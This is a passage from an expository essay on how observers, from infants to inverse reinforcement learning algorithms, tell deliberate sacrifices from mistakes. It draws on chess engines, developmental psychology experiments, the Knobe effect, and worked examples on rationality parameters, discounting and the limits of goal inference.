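Assuming that players choose good moves can even change what an observer thinks happened. An earlier version of the program gave a bonus to captures that won material. In one position, it ranked the capture of a queen, which matched the handwriting only 32 per cent, above a quiet rook move that matched it 86 per cent. The capture was a trap that would have lost to a pawn promotion. Trippen has since removed the bonus. The program now uses a model similar to Maia, trained on about 120,000 online games, so it is less likely to replace a real blunder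 with a better move.

### Players with secret preferences

In a thought experiment called Preference Chess, a hundred chess programs play a tournament under the ordinary rules, but some have hidden preferences about more than the result. A "bishop keeper" most prefers to give checkmate with both its bishops still on the board, and if it is checkmated, it prefers to have kept them. A "rook hunter" prefers capturing a rook and losing to drawing without capturing one. Other things being equal, every program prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, so most of their moves look normal.

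The programs don't know one another's preferences, and each has a reason to guess. A program that correctly identifies a rook hunter can ignore lines of play its opponent would never choose and search the rest more deeply. It might also offer a rook as bait. An analyst who assumed the hunter only wanted to win would record its capture of the rook as a blunder.

A program that holds on to its bishops may be aiming only to win, but have a badly written evaluation that overrates bishops. Suppose it refuses to give up a bishop for a rook, which lowers its chance of winning from 60 per cent to 50. If its only goal is to win, the refusal is an error. If its goal also counts keeping both bishops as equal to an extra 15 percentage points of winning chance, the refusal is correct. Programs with these two goals make the same move here, and could be built to make the same move in every position.

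Badly set values are a common problem in chess programming. Albert Silver reports that, according to Hsu, Deep Blue's evaluation had more than 6,000 positional parameters, and he points out that the team had to get all of them right. A parameter set too high would make a machine consistently play for something that didn't help it win.

A position in which giving up a bishop forces immediate checkmate might separate the two explanations, but only if the program can see a mate one move away. A program that merely overrates bishops should then take the win, because its evaluation of the pieces no longer matters once the game is over, while one that cares enough about its bishops might refuse. The person who proposed Preference Chess conceded that if the observer can't assume any competence, even a choice with immediate consequences might be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem generalizes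 this point. A later suggestion in the discussion, to watch whether the program changes its choices with repetition, requires an assumption about how the program learns.

### What an observer could have checked

In 2000, IBM released Deep Blue's logs, which record the search depth, the evaluation and the expected line of play for each move. They resolve most of Kasparov's questions about game 2, but they came out three years too late to help him. Relying on them also requires trusting IBM. A reader of Albert Silver's 2015 article objected that the company could have altered them, and that only a demonstration on the same machine, which IBM had dismantled, would have proved anything. The engineers had a further clue about the rook move in game 1 that Kasparov lacked, because they had already seen the same bug give away a pawn for no chess reason.

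AlphaGo's commentators could have looked up its objective, because DeepMind had described the training in *Nature* in January 2016, two months before the match. The program's running estimate of its chance of winning would have shown whether it rated a slack move as safe, but not whether that rating was correct. In game 4 the estimate was wrong for several moves, and an observer would have needed an independent analysis of the position to detect the error.

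The simplest way to check the resignation capture was to ask the player or somebody who had been in the room. An observer can't rely on a bishop-keeping program to answer, but might be able to read its code. If the code values a bishop at 6 points instead of the usual 3, that explains why the program keeps its bishops, but not whether the 6 is a mistake about how to win or part of the program's aim. The observer would have to ask whoever wrote the program.

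## How do people judge whether a costly act was meant?

In daily life, people usually judge one another's actions within seconds, without the fixed rules, strong engine and occasional player's logs that a chess analyst has. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If she was heading where she first seemed to be, she has wasted her time. She may be behaving erratically or have changed her mind. She may also have finished an errand that the observer missed, such as posting a letter, in which case she wasted nothing.

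According to the main psychological account, people expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, so they choose between such explanations by looking for a goal that would make the observed behaviour efficient.

### The teleological stance

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) call explaining actions by their ends the teleological stance, and propose that one-year-olds already use it. An observer taking this stance assumes that the agent takes the most efficient available route to its goal. If the observer knows two of the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation, they can often work out the third. For example, if commuters hurrying to a station all walk around a patch of bare pavement, a person across the street may guess that the cement is wet.

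The best-known evidence comes from an experiment summarised in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998). Nine-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large circle, which they had never seen it do. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the result suggests that they expected the circle to stop jumping once the jump had no purpose. *Better Together* reports a similar result with 14-month-olds, who looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took the costlier way to a goal and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one.

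Csibra and Gergely argue that infants could do this without attributing any thoughts to the circle. The infant only needs to see the obstacle and where the movement ends to judge whether the jump makes sense. But an observer who reasons just this way cannot recognise a false belief. Such an observer has to find another goal for the walk to the closed café, or give up on explaining it, because the walk was not a way to get coffee.

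According to Csibra and Gergely, children later solve this problem by imagining a situation in which the café is open, so that the walk is efficient, and attributing that situation to the walker as a belief. They compare this step to the invention of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of any real number. They hypothesize that children learn to understand some errors by extending a method they first used to understand successful actions, but accept that their experiments don't rule out infants attributing desires from the start.

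### What effort reveals about value

An efficient agent won't take more trouble over a goal than the goal is worth, so the cost it accepts is evidence of how much it wants the goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants reason this way. They assumed that an agent weighs the reward of reaching a goal against the cost of the action:

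utility = reward − cost

In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one target but refuse to jump a medium barrier for it. The character jumped a medium barrier to reach a second target but refused a high one. If the low, medium and high jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, an agent that acts only when the reward exceeds the effort must value the first target at between 1 and 2 units, and the second at between 2 and 3. The character accepted and refused each target equally often, so the infants couldn't tell which it preferred by counting its choices.

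The researchers then put the character between the two targets with no barriers. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it went to the target it had worked less hard to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it went to the other. The infants seem to have expected the character to choose the target it had worked harder to reach.

Higher jumps are also longer and faster, so Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments to check that the infants were responding to effort. With ramps of different steepness, another 24 infants looked for 30.9 seconds at the unexpected choice and 27.1 at the expected one. With gaps of different widths, 32 infants looked for 23.1 and 17.5 seconds, respectively. The pattern held when the visible signs of effort changed, which supports the idea that infants track something more general than the height or length of a jump.

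Accepting a cost reveals a preference only if the agent knew the cost. In these animations the character always looked at the obstacle and never failed, but an observer who allowed for errors would draw a weaker conclusion. If the character had mistaken the medium barrier for a low one, its jump would show only that it valued the second target at more than 1, as it did the first.

People also accept the risk of harm that may never happen, such as a fall. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) kept a character's jumps identical but varied the depth of the trench beneath. Thirty-two 13-month-olds looked for 24.6 seconds when the character chose the target for which it had risked the shorter fall, and for 21.5 seconds when it chose the one for which it had risked the longer fall. Ten-month-olds didn't show the effect consistently. The older infants apparently considered what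 would have happened if the jump had failed, as an observer must do to recognise a successful gamble.

Looking times are an indirect measure, and a related finding, that infants predict actions from their goals, has not held up. FORRT's *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions*, an entry in an online record of replication attempts, lists a failed replication by several laboratories. In that study, Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) found that infants anticipated the path of a movement and not its goal. The study tested what infants predict before an action is complete, so it doesn't directly contradict the experiments on effort, but it is a reason to treat claims about infants' understanding with some caution.

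### Accidents and failed attempts

Other experiments have tested whether infants distinguish what an adult meant to do from what the adult did by accident. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, showed 20 infants an adult performing two-step actions on objects that then produced an interesting result. The adult said "There!" after some actions, to mark them as intended, and "Woops!" after others, to mark them as accidental. When the infants got a turn, they copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as the accidental ones.

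The adult's voice gave the infants a clue that an observer of silent behaviour would not have. The infants might also have learned that "Woops!" goes with things they shouldn't do, without understanding that the adult had made a mistake. The experiment shows that infants treat the two kinds of action differently, but it is weaker evidence about why.

In *Unwilling Versus Unable* (Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), an adult passed toys to an infant but sometimes failed to hand one over, so the infant was the one who lost out. Sometimes the adult was unwilling, for example holding out a toy and then pulling it back to tease the infant. At other times the adult tried to give the toy but couldn't, for example because it kept slipping away. From nine months of age, infants reacted with more impatience when the adult was unwilling, reaching more or turning away. Six-month-olds showed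 no such difference. The older infants were evidently responding to more than the missing toy, although they may have relied on cues such as the adult's expression and movements.

### Inverse planning

Baker and colleagues turned the assumption that agents act efficiently into a mathematical model of human judgment. In their method, called inverse planning, the observer considers how an agent would plan for each possible goal and works backwards from the actions to the goal. The model uses the Bayesian inference described earlier, with a Boltzmann planner and a cost for each step. The observer's conclusion depends heavily on the kinds of goals the model allows, so Baker and colleagues compared several versions.

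In one version, the agent has a single fixed goal, so every detour counts as noise. In another, the agent can change its goal along the way, and in a third, it can visit a subgoal before reaching its final goal. The researchers also tested a simple rule of thumb based only on the agent's latest move. These versions roughly match the explanations an onlooker might consider for the woman in the street, from erratic behaviour to a hidden errand.

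In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze and rated which of three marked places it was heading for. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to one of the places. People thought that place a less likely goal when the dot went around the wall despite the gap, but not when it took the same path and there was no gap. If the dot skipped the shortcut but later turned towards the place, people quickly changed their minds, and the best model treated the turn as a change of goal.

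A second group of 16 saw the whole path first and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at earlier points. In the third experiment, 23 people watched a dot make one or more journeys and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

| What the model assumes | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
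|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, with noise | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No version did best in every case. People seem to explain detours differently depending on the question and what they have seen. The simple rule of thumb is often nearly as good as full inverse planning when the goal is clear from the agent's current direction.

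The third experiment is the most useful for recognising deliberate sacrifice. People inferred a subgoal when the dot took a long detour through a particular point, and they grew more confident when it detoured through the same point on further journeys. They didn't infer one when a wall explained the detour. Adding a subgoal at every turn would fit any path perfectly, but Bayesian inference limits this because elaborate goals start with a lower probability.

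Suppose that a commuter would detour past a shop by chance on one evening in 20, and that someone with a regular errand there would always pass it. If an observer initially gives the errand a probability of 1 in 50, one detour raises it to 29 per cent and a second raises it to 89 per cent, assuming that accidental detours are independent. But a commuter who wrongly believes that the road past the shop is quicker will also take it every evening, without any errand. Repetition is therefore good evidence against a slip, but not against a false belief or a bad habit. The models of Baker and colleagues couldn't represent the commuter's mistake, because they assumed that the agent knew the whole maze.

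### Making sense of blunders

Alanqary and colleagues asked whether people allow for richer kinds of error when they infer a goal. The model agent introduced earlier can confuse its goal, plan too few steps ahead or make a slip. It plans a random number of steps ahead, using a slightly noisy search, and carries out each partial plan before planning again. In the maze task, the agent can run out of keys because it ignores the doors when judging its distance from a gem.

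The researchers set the chance of a slip at 5 per cent per step, the value that best fitted people's answers. In the task with lettered blocks, the agent confuses its goal only temporarily, so it can correct a misspelling later. To model the observer, the researchers use a search algorithm that tracks many possible goals and plans as the actions unfold.

How far someone gets before correcting an error helps to show what kind of error it was. A person who turns back for their keys one step out of the house may have made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop more probably failed to plan. Alanqary and colleagues designed their animations with such differences in mind, but acknowledged that some sequences could have more than one explanation.

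In the keys-and-gems task, people recruited online watched 16 animations of an agent trying to reach one of three gems. Some agents took the best route, while others took a few false steps, had to go back for a key, or used up their keys and locked themselves out. At several points, participants chose the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal, and they earned more money for giving the right one a higher probability. The researchers excluded two people who failed the checks, leaving 18. The full model's answers correlated with these participants' average judgments at 0.87.

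The models differ most on the agent that locks the red gem out of its own reach. The full model, like people, infers that the agent wants the red gem, while the Boltzmann observer shifts to the yellow one. An agent that wanted the red gem but hadn't thought far enough ahead would open the first door, so the full model can explain the move without a goal for which it would have been wise.

The block task produced a similar contrast. Participants knew that the agent was trying to spell one of five words, and each watched 10 of 16 animations. In one, the agent built "paer". People concluded that it wanted "pear" as soon as the four letters were in the tower, and remained confident when it corrected the order. The Boltzmann observer assigned more probability to a word like "reap", because the agent could reach it from "paer" in fewer moves. Across all the animations, the full model's inferences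 had a correlation of 0.86 with the average judgments of the 27 people included.

On the maze animations that contained only slips, two simpler models that treated every error as a random action matched people's judgments slightly better than the more elaborate model did. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning errors in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which looks much like noise. An observer who knows that an agent's only fault is clumsiness doesn't need a theory of bad planning. But the simpler models did much worse when agents in the maze made serious planning errors, and an observer doesn't usually know in advance which kind of error to expect.

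Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether there had been a mistake in each of the last two animations they watched. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none. When there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze task and 70 per cent in the block task, but participants correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. People could therefore infer the goal without being able to explain what had gone wrong. To judge a costly act, an observer who has identified the goal must still decide whether the agent knowingly accepted the cost. The experiment didn't test that judgment.

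### Agreement is not accuracy

A high correlation with human judgments shows that a model reproduces how people attribute goals, but those attributions may be wrong. In the experiments of Baker and colleagues, the agent was a dot on a screen with no goal, and the researchers compared the models only with what people thought. Alanqary and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but the correct answer was the goal they had in mind when they designed the animation. They could have designed the same movements for an agent that wanted to open the first door and had no interest in gems. People who chose the red gem would then have been wrong, and a model that agreed with them would have scored just as well.

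The tasks also made the problem easier than it often is outside a laboratory. Participants knew that the goal was one of three gems in the keys-and-gems task and one of five words in the block task. Someone trying to understand why a colleague resigned has no list of possible goals, and may never think of the true one.

### When a bad outcome looks intended

People's judgments about intention also depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that they don't care at all about the environment and just want to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme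 helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had caused it intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said that he had intentionally helped. This difference is now known as the Knobe effect. In 2018 a replication project called Many Labs 2 repeated the comparison with nearly 8,000 people in many countries and found a larger difference than Knobe had.

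Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias. Knobe argued that moral considerations are part of what people ordinarily mean by "intentionally", in which case the participants were using the word correctly. Others think people who want to blame the chairman exaggerate how much the chairman intended the harm. Either way, the answers are a poor guide to what the chairman was trying to achieve, which was profit in both versions.

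The philosopher Edouard Machery (2008) suggested in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that people see the harm as a drawback the chairman knowingly accepted to make the profit, and that they regard such drawbacks as intentional. In one of his stories, a man orders the largest smoothie in a shop, hears that it now costs a dollar more, and says he doesn't care. Nearly everyone said that he had paid the extra dollar intentionally. In another version, he hears that the drink comes in a free commemorative cup and is equally indifferent. Fewer than half said that he had obtained the cup intentionally.

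Machery's explanation makes some sense. The extra dollar is a reason not to buy the drink, so paying it shows more about how much the man wants it than accepting a free cup would. Infants in the effort experiments appear to draw a similar conclusion. But the philosopher Ron Mallon found in 2008 that the Knobe effect persists in stories about terrorists who would not have regarded the harm as a cost. Machery's explanation therefore can't easily account for the whole effect, unless people are counting costs by their own values instead of the agent's.

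The chairman was indifferent to the environment, so he gave up nothing by harming it, however much the person judging the case cares about it. Treating the harm as a sacrifice would therefore be a serious mistake. A computer model designed to match people's answers would have to classify the harm as intentional and the benefit as unintentional, even though the chairman wanted the same thing both times.

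## What does inverse reinforcement learning conclude from a costly act?

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the agent's actual goal, not the goal people would attribute to it. The calculation is much the same as in Baker and colleagues' inverse planning. When an act looks costly, the result depends heavily on what the observer assumed before seeing it.

Suppose a gardener has a healthy lilac. Lilacs form their flower buds the summer before, so cutting the bush back in winter removes most of the spring flowers. Each winter the gardener either cuts the bush or leaves it alone, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The observer considers two possible goals. Goal W, the expected one, is to have flowers, and it makes cutting worth −3. Goal X, which has a prior probability of 2 per cent, is to keep the bush low for the view, and it makes cutting worth +1. Both values for cutting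 are action values, so they include any later effects of the cut.

One winter the gardener cuts the bush. If the gardener is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the probability of this is 0.047 under W and 0.731 under X. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.0465 for W and 0.0146 for X, so the probability of X rises from 2 per cent to about 24 per cent. The observer should still think the gardener wants flowers and made a mistake. If the gardener cuts the bush again the next winter, the probability of X rises to about 83 per cent.

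### How much noise to assume

These conclusions depend on β. The table repeats the calculation with three values.

| Assumed β | Chance of a cut under W | Chance of a cut under X | X after one cut | X after two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.289 | 0.574 | 4% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.731 | 24% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.953 | 99% | almost 100% |

The gardener does the same thing in every row. With β = 0.3, the observer treats two cuts as probable mistakes and needs eight to be 83 per cent sure that the gardener doesn't want flowers. With β = 3, one cut makes the observer almost certain of this. An observer who assumes perfect choices would rule out W after one cut. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, shows that this assumption tolerates no error in the observer's model of the agent.

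*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work often fixed β by rule of thumb or left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. The researchers tested the effect of this choice by simulating people who demonstrated a task in a small grid world, compared two routes, or told a robot when to stop. When the simulated people made many mistakes, an observer that assumed β = 1 inferred their goals much less accurately than one that had first estimated β from how each person pursued goals the observer already knew.

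Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. They proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if the gardener wants flowers, the observer assigns a cut under W a probability of at most exp(−3β). The observer also becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, so it may be very sure of the wrong goal.

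They therefore recommend erring toward a low β. This is good advice when the candidate goals start out about equally likely, but it can mislead the observer when the true goal is rare. If the gardener really cares about the view, then even after five winters of cutting, an observer who assumes β = 0.3 will still think flowers are the more likely goal.

The observer can't estimate β from the cuts alone, because the formula contains only the product of β and the value of the act. A gardener with β = 0.3 who loses 10 by cutting behaves exactly like one with β = 1 who loses 3. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating β requires a known reward function for calibration. The table avoids this problem only because the observer has already assumed the values −3 and +1.

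The assumed noise level matters much less if the observer knows the agent's whole policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the Boltzmann model then tolerates any error in β. Suppose the observer knows that the gardener cuts the bush in exactly 4.7 per cent of winters. Assuming β = 0.3 would make the observer infer that a cut costs 10 instead of 3, but the observer would still correctly infer that the gardener prefers to leave the bush alone. The choice of β determines the conclusion when the observer has seen only a few acts and is comparing fixed candidate goals, as is usual when someone tries to explain an odd decision.

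Knowing the whole policy doesn't provide the same protection against other errors. The same paper proves that even a tiny mistake about the discount factor, or about what actions lead to, can in the worst case produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Considering only a limited set of reward functions might avoid the worst cases, if the set still includes the true one.

A larger mistake about the discount factor can turn a sacrifice into evidence for the wrong goal. Suppose the lilac is old, and cutting it loses 8 in flowers this year but brings 10 more next year. With γ = 0.5, the cut is worth −8 + 5 = −3. With γ = 0.9, it is worth −8 + 9 = +1. A patient gardener who wants flowers will cut the bush exactly as often as one who wants the view. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 will gradually conclude that the patient gardener doesn't care about flowers.

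### A mistake that repeats itself

So far, the observer has allowed only for random mistakes. For the healthy lilac, a third hypothesis, F, is that the gardener wants flowers but wrongly believes that winter cutting produces more of them. A gardener with this belief expects the cut to be worth +1, and so makes it with probability 0.731, as under X. Suppose the observer starts with 93 per cent on W, 5 on F and 2 on X, and again assumes β = 1.

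| | W: wants flowers, knows the facts | F: wants flowers, has a false belief | X: wants the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| After one cut | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| After two cuts | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| After ten cuts | almost 0% | 71% | 29% |

Including F reverses the observer's conclusion. After two cuts, the probability of X is 27 per cent instead of 83, and the probability that the gardener wants flowers is 73 per cent. As with the commuter's detours, repetition rules out random slips but not a false belief. However often the gardener cuts the bush, the ratio of F to X stays at 5 to 2, because both hypotheses predict each cut equally well. Adjusting β doesn't change the ratio either. The observer could learn more by telling the gardener about the buds and watching what the gardener does the next winter.

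F could also be a sacrifice if the gardener knows that the cut will mean fewer flowers this spring and is wrong only in expecting a larger display later.

Memory lapses can recur, as false beliefs do. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers a person's goals from what they type on their laptop. The person keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. Since people forget some strings of characters and not others, these lapses will be hard to represent in a standard model of the agent, and the program may infer that the person intends to keep resetting passwords.

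*Human irrationality* measured how much harm this kind of misreading does. The researchers simulated agents with various biases and compared an observer that knew each agent's bias with one that treated every agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed the observer's inferences far more than changing from one bias to another did. In one case, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a more distant one. The Boltzmann observer assumed the agent had considered both, so it concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much more valuable.

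Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β improved the inferences even when people's mistakes were systematic. In the gardener's case, an observer who hadn't thought of F would settle on X more slowly with a lower β. But after enough winters of cutting, the observer would still settle on X, because they would have no other explanation for such a regular habit.

### The paper that Alice puts off

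Steinhardt and Evans analyse an agent who appears to lose out by waiting. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work reduces her utility by 1 on whichever day she does it, and finishing earns her a later reward, R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She should do the task on day 1 if R is large enough to justify the work, and never do it otherwise, but she waits until day 9.

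They first ran the inference assuming that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, the observer was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning that Alice didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she did the work on the last day, the estimate jumped back to about where it had been before day 1. Without noise, Alice wouldn't have waited and then done the work, whether or not she cared about the paper, so the observer attributed the whole record to a high level of noise. That much noise could explain anything Alice did, so the observer learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

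Their second model allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, giving a positive or negative reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures her impatience. With k = 1, work that has a reward of −1 today seems only half as bad if she leaves it until tomorrow. A distant reward hardly changes in value from one day to the next, so she decides to work tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same decision again. On day 9 she can no longer put it off. An observer using this model never became confident that Alice didn't care about the task.

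Hyperbolic discounting can also explain why people pay for things they don't use. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the outset, so the agent joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home.

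An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind pays for the membership and never exercises. An agent that foresees the change never joins, and one that sticks to its original plan joins and exercises. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumes ordinary, exponential discounting would have to attribute the unused membership to noise or to the agent liking being a member.

The second model is more plausible for Alice, but her delay doesn't prove that she discounts hyperbolically. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, the work is equally tedious every day. If some days were easier, it could make sense to wait for one of them. Alice would then be sacrificing a little of her reward in the hope of a larger saving in effort.

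Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. They compare two people who each have thirty days to pay a parking fine and find paying more of a nuisance on some days than others. One is consistent over time, while the other is present-biased and gives everything after today only 80 per cent of the weight it would otherwise have. With slightly different patterns of daily nuisance, their chances of paying on any given day, if they haven't already paid, differ by less than 0.5 per cent. On the last day, both have a chance of just over 73 per cent.

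Heidhues and Strack also prove that, for people who foresee their own present bias either perfectly or not at all, an observer can assume any degree of bias and some pattern of daily payoffs will fit the record exactly, as long as the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. In another of their examples, the person has no bias, and the analyst knows the exact probability of finishing on each of five days. When the analyst assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of daily payoffs, the person appears to give the future only 56 to 82 per cent of its proper weight.

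Real records of delay are ambiguous in the same way. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, studied 173 psychology students who had to complete at least seven hours of experiments in a 16-week semester. Some did nearly all of it just before the deadline. In simulations, this pattern could come from ordinary discounting if the reward arrived only at the end of the semester, which made working late the best plan. It could also come from discounting effort more steeply than reward. One such simulated student planned at the start of the semester to begin in week 2, but by week 2 planned to begin in week 4. Some real students said they had waited for experiments that interested them. The researchers compared the simulated and real patterns only qualitatively, so the study shows that several explanations are plausible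 but not how common each one is.

Alice cared about finishing the paper whether she was procrastinating or waiting for an easier day. An observer needs to tell these explanations apart only to decide whether the delay was a mistake.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's reward at least explains her behaviour on the day she works. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person does 99 days of dull work for a goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys the work correctly predicts the first 99 days. The theory that the person is working towards a goal could predict all 100, but only if the observer understands the plan in detail. An observer who wrongly expects the person to take two days off will predict only 98 days correctly, and may prefer the wrong theory because it predicts better.

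This matters when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, an observer who believes the person enjoys the work will expect them to ignore it.

Bayesian inference compares theories by the probability each gives to the whole record. This is less crude than counting correct predictions, because a confident error about day 100 greatly lowers the probability a theory gives to the record. Suppose the enjoyment theory gives dull work a 99 per cent chance every day. Its probability for the full record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.004. A goal theory that gives a 98 per cent chance to what the person does each day, including day 100, gives the record a probability of about 0.13, which is 36 times as high.

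This advantage is fragile. If the goal theory is slightly vaguer and assigns each day's behaviour a probability of only 94 per cent, the probability of the whole record falls to 0.002, and the enjoyment theory fits better. If the observer stops watching after day 99, the record is more probable under the enjoyment theory (0.37) than under even the more precise version of the goal theory (0.14).

Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here would mean giving extra weight to day 100. But an observer who has never thought of the goal has no reason to single out that day.

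### Short records of many people

Records that follow one person for 100 days are fairly rare. Internet services have far more short records of many people. Economists distinguish panel data, which follow the same people over time, from repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with an election poll. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between two samples, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6 per cent may have switched to the candidate and 4 per cent away.

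Long plans disappear in cross-sections in much the same way. If 100 people follow the 100-day plan but each started on a different day, then on any given day 99 are doing dull work and one is achieving the goal. A group of 99 people who enjoy dull work and one who prefers something else would look the same. A thousand more snapshots wouldn't help if each showed a different person for one day, because the observer would never see anyone's dull work lead to the goal.

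Some companies track individuals for years, but they mostly see what people do online. A website might record a student reading course notes almost every evening but not the final exam or the internship the student got as a result, so its data would include most of the student's effort but little of the benefit.

IRL works better on short records when people reach their goals within them. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A trip usually ends at the traveller's destination, so the record includes most travellers' goals. The record could still mislead an observer about a trainee taxi driver who takes long routes to learn the streets.

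In an introductory note to Steinhardt and Evans's essay, Rohin Shah points out that short records wouldn't be a problem if the observer had the person's entire policy. The policy would include what the person does on day 100 and what they would do if a shortcut appeared, but nobody has such a complete description of a real person.

### Would fine detail reveal the goal?

A critic might reply that real behaviour is more detailed than a list of dull days. Someone studying for an exam will spend more time on the topics likely to come up and stop once the exam is over, while someone studying for pleasure will follow their interests. An observer who understood the goal could predict these details, and the person's behaviour would eventually confirm the predictions.

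Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but doubt that it always holds in practice. Their main evidence comes from language models. Linguists describe sentences as trees, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. But models built around these trees predicted the next word less accurately than simpler models that treated a sentence as a sequence of words. Tree structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting it right did little to improve the average score. A long-term goal may likewise affect only a few of the actions in a record.

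Their answer is still a valid warning, but the language example is now less persuasive. Today's language models also process text in sequence without built-in trees, so the simpler design did prove more successful. But a network can learn structure that nobody built into it, as Maia-2 did with chess concepts. A model that predicts well without an explicit theory of goals may therefore have learned something about goals.

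Good prediction doesn't guarantee this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its answers were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the set of solar systems they used. The network had learned to predict the motion without learning its cause, although the data contained no human error and a simple law explained all of it.

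Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a similar network could learn about forces if they changed how it processed the data. They gave it continuous coordinates instead of sorting positions into thousands of bins, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a long stretch of each orbit, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. When the researchers limited it to the most recent positions, it represented the gravitational force instead.

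A model may therefore miss an explanation even when detailed data contain it, and the right assumptions can help the model find it. The researchers knew what to look for because Newton had already found the law. An observer of human behaviour usually has no known law to look for, and the restriction that worked for planets could be a poor choice for people. A planet's next position depends only on its current motion, but what a person does on day 60 of a plan may make sense only given what they decided on day 1.

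## Can unlimited observation separate mistakes from preferences?

So far, the observer has usually been missing something, such as the last day of a plan or the agent's discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what would remain uncertain if the observer knew the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The observer would learn nothing by watching longer, because they could already predict every action.

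Even with unlimited observation, an observer couldn't work out what the agent wants, or which of its acts are mistakes, without assuming something about how the agent turns goals into actions.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write p(R) = π when a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, and they call the pair (p, R) compatible with π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

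The proof takes two lines. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function. Assuming a particular planner doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either, because if that planner can produce the observed policy, some reward function will lead it to do so. A perfectly rational planner can produce any policy, since the reward function could reward the agent for following that policy. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can thus interpret any mistake as the successful pursuit of some goal.

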